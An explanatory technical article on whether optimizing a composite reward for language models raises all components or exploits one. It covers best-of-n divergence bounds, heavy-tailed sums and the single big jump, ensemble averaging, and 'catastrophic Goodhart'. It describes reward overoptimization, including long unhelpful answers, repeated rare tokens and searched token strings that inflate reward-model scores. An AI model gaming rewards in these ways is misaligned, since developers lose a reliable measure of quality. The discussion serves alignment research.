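# Combining many reward signals: does optimization spread across the components or exploit one?

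## What is a composite reward, and what does it mean for one component to dominate?

A composite reward is a single score that a developer computes from several component scores and uses to train an AI system or to choose among its outputs. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers who train language models commonly combine several partial measurements. These components might be five copies of a learned scoring model, separate scores for accuracy and politeness, or the twenty items on a checklist.

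Composite rewards are appealing partly because they promise robustness. Every measurement of answer quality has flaws, and training against a flawed measurement tends to produce answers that exploit the flaw. A flaw in one of twenty components may be less dangerous than a flaw in the only score if optimization pressure spreads over all twenty, but the other nineteen offer little protection if the pressure concentrates on the flawed one.

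### Where the component scores come from

Many components are reward models, which are trained to take a prompt and an answer and return one number predicting how much people will prefer that answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard recipe. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, so that the probability of people preferring the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead to 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so a single score means nothing on its own. The score comes from a linear layer at the end of the network, and nothing in the recipe caps it.

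A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge should consider factors including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore length.

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for an answer, and a judge scores the answer on each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form of the reward as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, where each s is the score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, uses the simplest version, in which every criterion is pass or fail, all weights are equal, and the reward is the fraction of criteria passed.

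### Two ways to push a score up

A developer can optimize a score by selection or by training.

Selection usually means best-of-n: draw n answers from the model, score them all, keep the highest. The model itself stays the same, but the answers that survive no longer follow its original distribution. The usual measure of how far they have moved is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of log(new probability / old probability). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a feel of the unit, confining a model to a fixed one-in-4,400 slice of its own answers moves it 8.4 nats. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

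log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking the starting model's answers by score and giving each its percentile u, from 0 to 1. All n draws fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the best draw's density. Log u averages −1/n under that density, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

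This argument assumes a continuum of answers with no ties or repeats. Several papers quoted the formula as an equality for language models, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. No amount of sampling can move its output by more than log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the largest probability the model gives to any one answer. The formula is therefore close to exact for long free-form answers, which rarely repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound with a more general argument that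 also covers continuous outputs.

The divergence grows slowly with n, from at most 1.8 nats at 16 draws to 5.9 at 1,000. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used up to 12,500 draws per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours.

Training changes the model's weights instead, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and maximize

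average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

A large β keeps the model close to where it began. Write π₀ for the starting model, x for the prompt, y for the answer and R for the reward. The best possible solution is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

The optimal model, π*, gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. For any candidate model, the objective equals a constant minus β times that model's KL divergence from π*, so no model scores higher than π*. The proof requires exp(R/β) to have a finite average under the starting model, which holds whenever the reward is bounded above or there are finitely many possible answers.

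Now let R be a composite, R = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, wrote out this case:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/β).

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each component multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor, exp(wᵢrᵢ/β). An answer that is one weighted point above average on each of four components gets the same boost as an answer that is four weighted points above average on one component and average on the other three. Of these two kinds of answer, the trained model therefore produces more of whichever kind the starting model produced more often.

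Nobody computes π* directly, because the normalizing constant is a sum over every possible answer, so reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it. Some also change the model from which the penalty is measured. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for training language-model agents that measures the penalty from the recent checkpoint that generated the data instead of a fixed starting model. Each step has the same exponential form. If every step starts from the exact result of the last, the exponential factors from T steps on the same reward multiply to exp(T·R/β), which gives the optimum for a penalty T times weaker.

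### Repeated measurements and different qualities

Composite rewards come in two kinds, and developers hope for different things from them.

In an ensemble, all the components, called members, try to measure the same thing. Coste and colleagues, for instance, trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The hope is that averaging the members' scores cancels their errors. A member's error is its score minus the true quality, meaning whatever the developer wanted the reward to measure. (Both must be on a common scale, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.) If five members make independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is 1/√5 as large, or about 45%. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the members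 share on the same answer, and models trained on the same data can easily share errors.

Unlike a single model, an ensemble also lets a developer measure disagreement, which is the spread of the members' scores on one answer. Developers can average the scores (the mean rule), but they sometimes take the lowest score (the minimum rule) or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average (the uncertainty-penalized rule).

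In a multi-quality reward, and in most rubrics, the components measure different things, such as correctness, clarity and safety. Combining them doesn't cancel out noise, because a clarity score is not another estimate of safety. Training is meant to satisfy every component, but a plain sum allows compensation, which means making up for failure on one component with points from others. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different patterns of passes and fails can add up to the same total and so earn the same reward. With ten equally weighted criteria, a medical answer that gets only the dosage wrong earns 0.9, the same as an answer whose only fault is a missing heading.

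The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Yazdani and colleagues treat criteria the way exam designers treat questions, as signs of one underlying quality that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate good answers from poor ones. To check this, they hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Averaged over four datasets, the prediction ranked an answer that passed the hidden criterion above one that failed it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the criteria in a rubric have something in common, but much of each verdict seems to be either specific to its criterion or noise from the judge.

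### Overoptimization and tails

Optimizing a score normally improves true quality at first. Overoptimization begins when the score keeps rising but true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer reflects progress toward the goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody, and repeated rare words or word fragments that happen to raise a reward model's output.

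How far optimization can exploit a component depends on how extreme its values get. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−μx) for every μ > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Human height is light-tailed. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* mentions the basketball player Sun Mingming, who at 2.32 metres is only about a third taller than an average man. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and the richest people own many thousands of times the average. Taleb (2020) illustrates the difference in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* with pairs of people picked at random. If two people's heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if their wealth adds up to $36 million, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

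A rubric reward that equals the fraction of criteria passed cannot exceed 1, so it cannot be heavy-tailed, but a reward model's score has no such built-in limit. By definition, a quantity X is heavy-tailed if exp(sX) has an infinite average for every positive s. Under a heavy-tailed reward, Dymetman's condition therefore fails for every β, and no optimum π* exists. Real models write answers of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so their scores always have a maximum and the optimum always exists. For these models, "heavy-tailed" describes how scores behave over the range that optimization reaches.

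### Three senses of domination

People who say that one component dominates a composite may mean any of three things.

People who say that one component dominates may mean that it supplies most of the excess score. Each component's contribution to the excess is its weighted average over the answers that selection or training ends up with, minus its weighted average over the starting model's answers. These contributions add up to the total excess. If the selected answers beat the starting model's average by ten points and nine of those come from one reward model out of ten, that reward model dominates. With heavy-tailed components, this can happen even when all of them have the same distribution, an effect that probabilists call the single big jump.

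Saying that one component dominates can mean that it decides the ranking because its scale is large. Suppose one component runs from 0 to 100 and nine others run from 0 to 1. Sorting answers by the total then gives nearly the same order as sorting by the large component alone, even for ordinary answers before any optimization. The nominal weights alone don't determine which component dominates in this sense. Yazdani and colleagues note that a criterion's points encode how much it should count, not how strongly its verdict separates the answers at hand. For example, a criterion worth half the points has no influence on the ranking if every answer passes it.

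Or they may mean that the component is the easiest to raise, so training raises it first. For example, a medical rubric might have one criterion for advising the patient to see a doctor and another for identifying a drug interaction. One stock sentence satisfies the first, but the second requires medical knowledge. The formula for π* gives a rough estimate of how easily training raises each component. When β is large, training raises the average of component i by about Cov(rᵢ, R)/β, where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. For components that vary independently, this equals wᵢ·Var(rᵢ)/β. Training therefore moves a component quickly if the model's answers already differ on it, and hardly moves a criterion that almost no answer satisfies. The formula leaves out other factors that affect real training runs, such as how easily the network learns a given behaviour.

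A component can dominate in one of these senses but not another. For example, a pass/fail criterion can supply only a limited excess but may be the easiest component to raise. Domination does little harm if the dominant component accurately measures the quality the developer cares about most. It is harmful when the excess is mostly error, or when points from one component offset failures on the rest. The question is whether hard optimization of a composite reward raises true quality across its components or draws most of its gain from a single component that is flawed, large in scale or heavy-tailed.

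## When a sum is pushed very high, do all components rise or only one?

In the rare cases where the sum of K independent components exceeds some high level x, every component is moderately high for some distributions, while for others one component is enormous and the rest look typical. Which happens depends mostly on the tails of the components' distributions. The core results go back to 1960s work on sums of random variables.

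### Comparing the costs

A rough version of the theory needs only the surprisal of a rare event, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Surprisal equals the KL divergence needed to restrict a model to the answers on which the event happens.

Suppose each component exceeds x with probability exp(−xᵇ) for some b > 0. If one component supplies the whole total, the cost is xᵇ. If all K components reach x/K, the cost is K·(x/K)ᵇ, which simplifies to

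K^(1−b) · xᵇ.

Suppose independent components each exceed x with probability exp(−xᵇ). With b = 2, which is close to the normal distribution, spreading a high total evenly over ten components has a tenth the negative log-probability of getting it from one, so spreading is more likely. With b = 1, the exponential distribution, the two are equal. With b = ½, spreading has about 3.2 times the negative log-probability, so one large component is more likely. Power-law tails favor one large component even more strongly. If a component exceeds x with probability x⁻³, the negative log-probability is 14 nats for one component reaching 100 and 69 nats for ten components each reaching 10.

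When a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the most likely way it can. For a very high sum, Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* calls the light-tailed case the "conspiracy principle", in which many terms are somewhat high together, and the heavy-tailed case the "catastrophe principle", in which one term is very high.

### Light tails: every component rises

Ten independent standard normals make a good test case because everything about them can be computed exactly. Suppose they sum to 30. The sum has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so this is 9.5 standard deviations out. Raising the mean of one standard normal by m costs m²/2 nats. Raising all ten by 3 therefore costs 10 × 4.5 = 45 nats, whereas raising one of them by 30 costs 450. (The exact probability that the sum exceeds 30 corresponds to 48 nats. The extra three come from a factor in front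 of the exponential.)

Given that the sum is exactly 30, each component is normal with mean 3 and variance 0.9. This is close to a standard normal shifted up by 3, and no component stands out from the others.

Sampling can't feasibly get that far, because 45 nats corresponds to roughly 10¹⁹ draws. The best of 12,500 draws has a sum of about 12, or 1.2 per component, and the excess is again spread evenly across the components.

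The general statement is the Gibbs conditioning principle, which Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) summarize as background in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*. It requires exp(sX), where X is one term of the sum, to have a finite average for all s near zero. When the sum is unusually large and the number of terms grows, the terms behave like independent draws from a shifted distribution under which that sum would be typical. No term becomes excessively large compared with the others.

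That result is for many terms, but composite rewards often have only five or ten. Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017), in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*, fix the number of terms, K, and let the level of the sum, x, go to infinity. For tails close to exp(−xᵇ) with b > 1, they also find that every term is near x/K when the sum is near x.

The even split depends on the components having the same distribution. When they differ, Asmussen and colleagues locate the most likely split at the point where one more unit from either component would lower the log-probability by the same amount. For normal distributions, this makes each component's share of the excess proportional to its variance, so a component with twice the standard deviation supplies four times as much. A difference in tail shape has a stronger effect, and one component can dominate even when both are light-tailed.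 If one component has tail exp(−x³), the other has tail exp(−x²), and their sum is 100, the log-probability falls at rates 3z² and 2(100 − z), where z is the contribution of the component with the thinner tail. These rates are equal at z ≈ 7.8, so the other component supplies 92% of the total. The imbalance gets worse as the total rises, because z grows only like the square root of the total.

Near the exponential distribution, knowing whether the components are light-tailed or heavy-tailed is not enough to predict how they share a large sum. Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, fixed the sum of two independent, identically distributed components at a large value and asked what fraction the first one supplies. Subject to a technical condition, if the logarithm of the density eventually curves downward, as it does for the normal, each component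 supplies about half. If it curves upward, one component supplies nearly everything. For an exact exponential, the log-density is a straight line and every split is equally likely. Lehtomaa gives the example of a density proportional to exp(−x − √x), which has a thinner tail than the exponential, yet its large sums come from one component. Normal and power-law components are far enough from this borderline for the simple light-versus-heavy rule to hold.

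### Subexponential tails: one component supplies the excess

The single big jump holds for a class of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. For positive components, the definition is that for every number of terms K,

P(X₁ + … + X_K > x) ~ K · P(X₁ > x),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. If components can be negative, the definition adds a second condition, that P(X > x + y)/P(X > x) tends to 1 for every fixed y. Raising a high bar by a fixed amount then hardly changes the odds of clearing it.

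For any independent components, the probability that the largest exceeds x is also about K · P(X₁ > x) when x is high. So the sum of subexponential components exceeds x about as often as the largest component does by itself. The standard heavy-tailed distributions are all subexponential, including power laws, lognormals and those with tails of the form exp(−xᵇ) with b < 1, but some other heavy-tailed distributions are not.

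If two independent components each exceed x with probability x⁻³, the probability that at least one exceeds 100 is about 2 in a million. The probability that both exceed 50 is (1/125,000)², or about 6 in 100 billion. A sum above 100 is therefore far more likely to come from one very large component than from two moderately large ones.

Armendáriz and Loulakis described how all the components behave when their sum S is large. For a fixed K, as x goes to infinity, the joint distribution of the components given S > x approaches the distribution obtained by choosing one component at random, drawing its value from the original distribution restricted to values above x, and drawing the other K − 1 independently from the unrestricted original distribution. The convergence is in total variation, which means that the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event tends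 to zero.

Suppose a composite reward had ten independent components with the same power-law tail. Answers with extreme totals would be extreme on one component and, on average, no better than the starting model's answers on the other nine, because in the limit an extreme total gives no information about those nine.

The component that jumps usually overshoots the level x. If its tail probability falls as x⁻ᵃ, the probability that a jump past x also exceeds (1 + u)x tends to (1 + u)⁻ᵃ as x grows. For a = 3, half of the jumps end at least 26% above x.

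The components can have different distributions. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) covers the case where component i has a tail asymptotically equal to cᵢ times a common subexponential tail. The probability that the sum exceeds x is then asymptotically (c₁ + … + c_K) times the common tail, and the probability that component i is the one that jumps approaches cᵢ/(c₁ + … + c_K). Some cᵢ can be zero, so if only one component has a power-law tail and the others have thinner tails, the probability that the jump is in that component approaches 1.

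### Where the switch happens

These theorems hold in the limit, and in practice an optimizer may not push the sum high enough for the single jump to dominate.

Suppose a sum has nine standard normal components and a tenth that exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. The sum of the nine normals has a standard deviation of 3. The table compares two ways of reaching a level s, through the nine normals together or through the tenth component alone.

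| Level s | Nine normals together | Tenth component alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.00135 | 0.00137 |
| 18 | 0.000000001 | 0.00017 |

At s = 5, the nine normals are six times as likely as the tenth component to reach that level. At s = 9, the two probabilities are almost equal, and at s = 18, the tenth component is about 170,000 times as likely to reach it. The best of n draws lands near the level that one draw in n exceeds. The two probabilities at s = 9 add up to 1 in 370, so that level corresponds to the best of a few hundred draws.

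The table leaves out mixed cases, such as the nine together reaching 6 while the tenth reaches 3, which are common near the crossover. Numerical integration over all combinations includes them. The total of all ten exceeds 9 about once in 107 draws, and in those cases the tenth component supplies a little over a quarter of the excess. The total exceeds 12 about once in 800 draws, and then the tenth supplies about two-thirds. The crossover is gradual, but it still happens at a few hundred draws.

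Someone who tested this composite with 20 draws per prompt would see all the components improve, and the reward would appear to work well. With 10,000 draws per prompt, the same composite would mostly select for the tenth component, even though the components are unchanged.

For many components with the same distribution, a theorem of Nagaev makes the two routes explicit. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, take it as their starting point. Let the components have mean zero, standard deviation σ and a tail close to x⁻ᵃ with a > 2. Under a mild extra condition on the moments, as K grows, and for any x of at least √K,

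P(S > x) ≈ P(Z > x/(σ√K)) + K · P(X₁ > x),

where Z is a standard normal. The normal term is the probability that all the components rise together, and K · P(X₁ > x) is the probability of a single jump. Mixed routes become negligible in this limit. The two terms are of similar size when x is near

σ · √((a − 2) · K · log K).

This formula also shows how far extra components postpone the switch. Putting the crossover level into the jump term gives a probability of about K^(1−a/2), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the number of draws needed to reach the switch grows roughly like K^(a/2−1). Doubling the number of components therefore roughly doubles the number of draws the developer can take before single jumps dominate if the exponent a is 4, and roughly quadruples it if a is 6. If a is below 2, the variance is infinite, and Berger and colleagues show that every large deviation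 of the sum, on any scale, comes from one jump, so there is no switch to postpone.

Adding components helps more when the tails are thinner than any power law but still subexponential. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026), in *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, analyze tails of the form exp(−c·xᵇ) with 0 < b < 1. The sum of K components behaves like a normal variable up to a scale of K^(1/(2−b)). Beyond that scale, a high sum is more likely to come from one very large component than from many rising together. The negative log-probability of reaching the switch grows like K^(b/(2−b)) nats. With b = ½ this is the cube root of K, so having eight times as many components doubles the negative log-probability and squares the number of draws needed.

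So spreading a reward over many similar components allows somewhat more optimization before it becomes unsafe. How much more depends on the tails of the components' distributions, and a single component with a much heavier tail than the rest can eliminate the benefit.

### What averaging buys

The same arithmetic applies to the errors of an ensemble under the mean rule if its K members err independently. The average error exceeds t when the errors sum to more than Kt.

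If members' errors are independent and standard normal, a single member overrates an answer by t or more with probability of about exp(−t²/2), and the average of K members does so with probability of about exp(−K·t²/2). For example, a single member overrates an answer by 3 or more about once in 740 answers, while the average of ten members does so with probability of about 10⁻²¹.

For errors with a subexponential tail of x⁻ᵃ, the single big jump gives

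P(average > t) ≈ K · (Kt)⁻ᵃ = K^(1−a) · t⁻ᵃ.

Averaging K members reduces the probability of a large overrating only by the factor K^(1−a). With ten members and a = 3, that factor is 1/100 at every high t. One member overrates an answer by 10 once in 1,000 answers, and the average still does so about once in 100,000. If the errors are normal, averaging ten members multiplies the nats needed to reach a given error by ten, but if they follow this power law, it adds only 4.6 nats, however large the error.

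Averaging still helps against heavy tails. In a search of 12,500 draws, the largest error is about 23 for a single power-law member and about 5 for the average of ten. For normal errors, the figures are 3.8 and 1.2, so averaging shrinks the largest error by a larger factor in the heavy-tailed case. But with a thousand times as many draws, the largest error in the average rises from 5 to 50 for power-law members, and from 1.2 to only 1.7 for normal members.

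The two kinds of error are also distributed differently across the ensemble's members. When ten members with power-law errors have an average error of 5, typically one is off by about 50 and the other nine are roughly right. The members therefore disagree sharply, and rules based on the minimum or the median rely on that disagreement.

Averaging helps less as a falls towards 1. At a = 1.2, ten members reduce the probability of a large error by only 37%. At a = 1 the factor K^(1−a) equals 1, so averaging no longer helps, and below that it makes large errors more likely. Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger version for Pareto distributions, which are pure power laws above a minimum value. If the mean is infinite (a ≤ 1), a weighted average of independent copies exceeds every threshold, not only very high ones, at least as often as a single copy does. *Diversification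 for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) contrasts this with the case a > 1, where the mean is finite and averaging makes the distribution less spread out. Real reward scores are bounded, so an infinite-mean distribution can at most describe their errors over the range that a search covers.

### When the components depend on each other

The discussion so far assumed independent components, but the members of an ensemble are often dependent. The single big jump principle can still hold under dependence, or it can fail, and Foss and Richards give examples of both.

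The simplest failure is complete dependence. If all the components are copies of one another, they all jump together.

In a more realistic case, each component is the sum of an independent part and a part shared by all components, so Xᵢ = ξᵢ + η. Let the independent parts have tail x⁻ᵃ and the shared part x⁻ᶜ. Foss and Richards show that their conditions for the single big jump hold if a < c, meaning that the independent parts have the heavier tail. If the shared part has the heavier tail, a very large sum usually comes from a large η, which raises every component at once.

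For an ensemble, η is a shared error, and the average contains all of it. The probability that the average error exceeds t is then roughly

K^(1−a) · t⁻ᵃ + t⁻ᶜ.

With ten members, a = 3 and c = 4, the independent errors have the heavier tail, so the theorem guarantees a single big jump in the limit. But averaging cuts their term by a factor of 100, so the shared term remains larger until t = 100, where each term has a probability of 1 in 100 million. In any search of realistic size, the worst answers would be the ones that all ten members overrate. Optimizing against an average therefore pushes towards errors that the members share.

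Dependence can also enter through the tails themselves. Foss and Richards consider components that are independent once a common random exponent is known. One can picture prompts that make every judge erratic at the same time. If the components have tails (1 + x)⁻ʰ, and the shared h is uniform between 1 and 2, the single big jump survives. They then take tails exp(−xʰ) with h uniform between 0 and 1. Here h can come arbitrarily close to zero, where the tails are extremely heavy, and a very large sum is evidence that this has happened. A large sum of two such components still requires at least one of them to be large by itself. However, given that one exceeds a high level, the other exceeds it too about 22% of the time. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its own integrals give 0.22.)

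Foss and Richards note that if one component has a sufficiently thinner tail than another, adding it leaves the tail of the sum unchanged, no matter how strongly the two depend on each other. In the example with nine normal components and one power-law component, the normals could be correlated with the power-law component in any way without affecting the far tail of the sum.

An ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor guide to extreme totals because it describes how components move together over typical answers, whereas the single-big-jump principle depends on whether they reach extreme values together. Foss and Richards mention earlier work by Albrecher, Asmussen and Kortschak in which the principle holds for some forms of dependence, however strong. Probabilists are still working out which forms preserve it, and *Asymptotics for a nonstandard risk model with multivariate subexponential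 claims* (2026) includes a survey of the known ones.

### When each component has a cap

Developers can clip a component, so that any value above a cap counts as the cap. This keeps any single component from raising the sum without limit, but the increase may still not spread across all of them.

Kerriou and Mörters (2022) found in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* that, when components are capped, a very large total comes from as few of them as possible. They take K independent components with power-law tails and a finite mean, cap each at K, and consider cases where the total exceeds its average by about ρK, where ρ is not a whole number. As K grows, the number of unusually large components is almost certainly ρ rounded up. For example, an excess of 2.4K comes from exactly three components, each comparable in size to the cap. These three supply essentially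 all of the excess, while the rest still add up to their usual total. Some of the three can fall short of the cap, since together they need to supply only 2.4K. The result also covers some limits that level off gradually instead of cutting off sharply.

A cap makes the search harder. Suppose ten independent components each exceed x with probability x⁻³ and are capped at 10, so each reaches its cap in 1 answer in 1,000. At least one component is at its cap in about 1 answer in 100, at least two in 1 in 22,000, and at least three in 1 in 8 million. Each further capped component therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by a few hundred. Without the cap, raising one component from 10 to 20 would multiply that number by only eight.

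Gantert and colleagues study a related case, in which random vectors with m coordinates are added and the total must be large in every coordinate. At most m of the vectors need to be unusually large, and sometimes one is enough, because a single vector can be large in several coordinates. If many judges each scored an answer on three qualities, and a developer demanded a high total on all three, the analogous prediction is that up to three judges would supply the excess.

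Applying the theorem of Kerriou and Mörters to clipped rewards is an inference, because their cap grows in proportion to the number of components as that number goes to infinity, whereas a developer has a fixed number of components and a fixed cap. The inference is reasonable when the cap is far above a component's ordinary variation and the excess is a few times the cap. It breaks down when the cap is low. A component with a fixed cap is light-tailed, and with many such components a high average score again requires a rise across the components. A rubric's pass/fail criteria are the extreme case, since an equally weighted total close to the maximum is possible only if nearly all of them pass.

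## Do real reward scores have heavy tails?

The single big jump matters in practice only if reward scores are heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer reaches. If the scores are close to normal there, independent components rise together instead.

### What a heavy tail makes possible

Heavy tails cause problems even for a single reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error and examines whether a KL penalty controls the error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, then models exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

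Their proof constructs the model. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. Each of those answers is worth at least t, so the mean reward rises by roughly c or more. The cost in KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

For a heavy-tailed reward, −log P(reward > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the mean reward shrinks to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, −log P(reward > t) grows as fast as t, and the KL divergence levels off near c. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by about ten points or more (c = 10).

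| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | Cost with tail x⁻³ | Cost with tail exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

There are cheaper ways to gain ten points from the exponential reward, but none costs less than 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the mean of a light-tailed quantity returns to its starting value as the KL divergence goes to zero. If true quality is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, some models therefore get enormous rewards with answers no better on average than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result holds even if error and quality are not independent.

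This proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit under a fixed penalty, which could let quality grow too. They worry more about what happens when developers cap the divergence, because once the reward is large, a model at the cap gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

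Light tails allow a much better outcome. Suppose error and quality are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. Then the optimal model's mean quality grows without bound as the penalty β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal model shows why. The factor exp(reward/β) splits into exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. Optimization wastes some divergence on error, but quality rises as if the error were absent. (Strictly, the tails must be thinner than every exponential, or no optimal model exists once β is small enough.)

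The same split appears when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and raises that threshold. If the error is subexponential and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average quality of the remaining answers falls back to the starting model's average. This is the single big jump, with quality and error as the two components. If the error has a tail as thin as the normal distribution's, the average quality of the remaining answers grows without bound, provided quality has no upper limit.

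Without independence, light tails guarantee much less. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the score is exact, except for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come from middling answers, because a large error there is more likely than quality that high. However hard the selection, average quality never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the better answers within the middling band, so the limit is 1.)

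### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

They judged the tails partly with probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal or exponential distribution. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law x⁻ᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k.

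The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of the range, which would suggest a tail like x⁻⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. The result on Llama's texts matters more because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

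Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about exp(−1,340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be 13.35 nats from Llama. Its mean reward would be only about 0.026 higher according to the paper, or 0.019 when calculated from the scores it prints. Restricting Llama to the top 1 in 630,000 of its own answers would also move it 13.35 nats, and would raise the mean reward far more.

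The evidence from 2024 therefore points to light tails, with one unclear case. It covers two models that are now old, and a sample of 30,000 contains almost no information about answers much rarer than one in 30,000 (about 10 nats). The measurements are also of the reward, while the theorems about quality depend on the error. Still, a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy-tailed quality would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error for the reward to be light-tailed.

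The assumption that error is independent of quality is less well supported than the assumption of light tails. OpenAI researchers had already observed overoptimization with small reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, because answers that raise the error may have features that make them worse. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

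### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Scores from newer reward models also look light-tailed on ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and scored them with a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

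Researchers can see the whole distribution of reward scores for one-token answers by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the scores ran from about −9.6 to 4.6, and the best twenty or so were all between 3.8 and 4.6, so no single token stood far above the rest. This is only modest support for light tails, because longer answers leave much more room for extreme scores.

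Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated an index that equals 1/a for a power law x⁻ᵃ, zero for normal and exponential tails, and less than zero for many distributions with a hard upper limit. On a classifier's toxicity probabilities for text from four language models, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2. Those values would mean extremely heavy tails, which numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.

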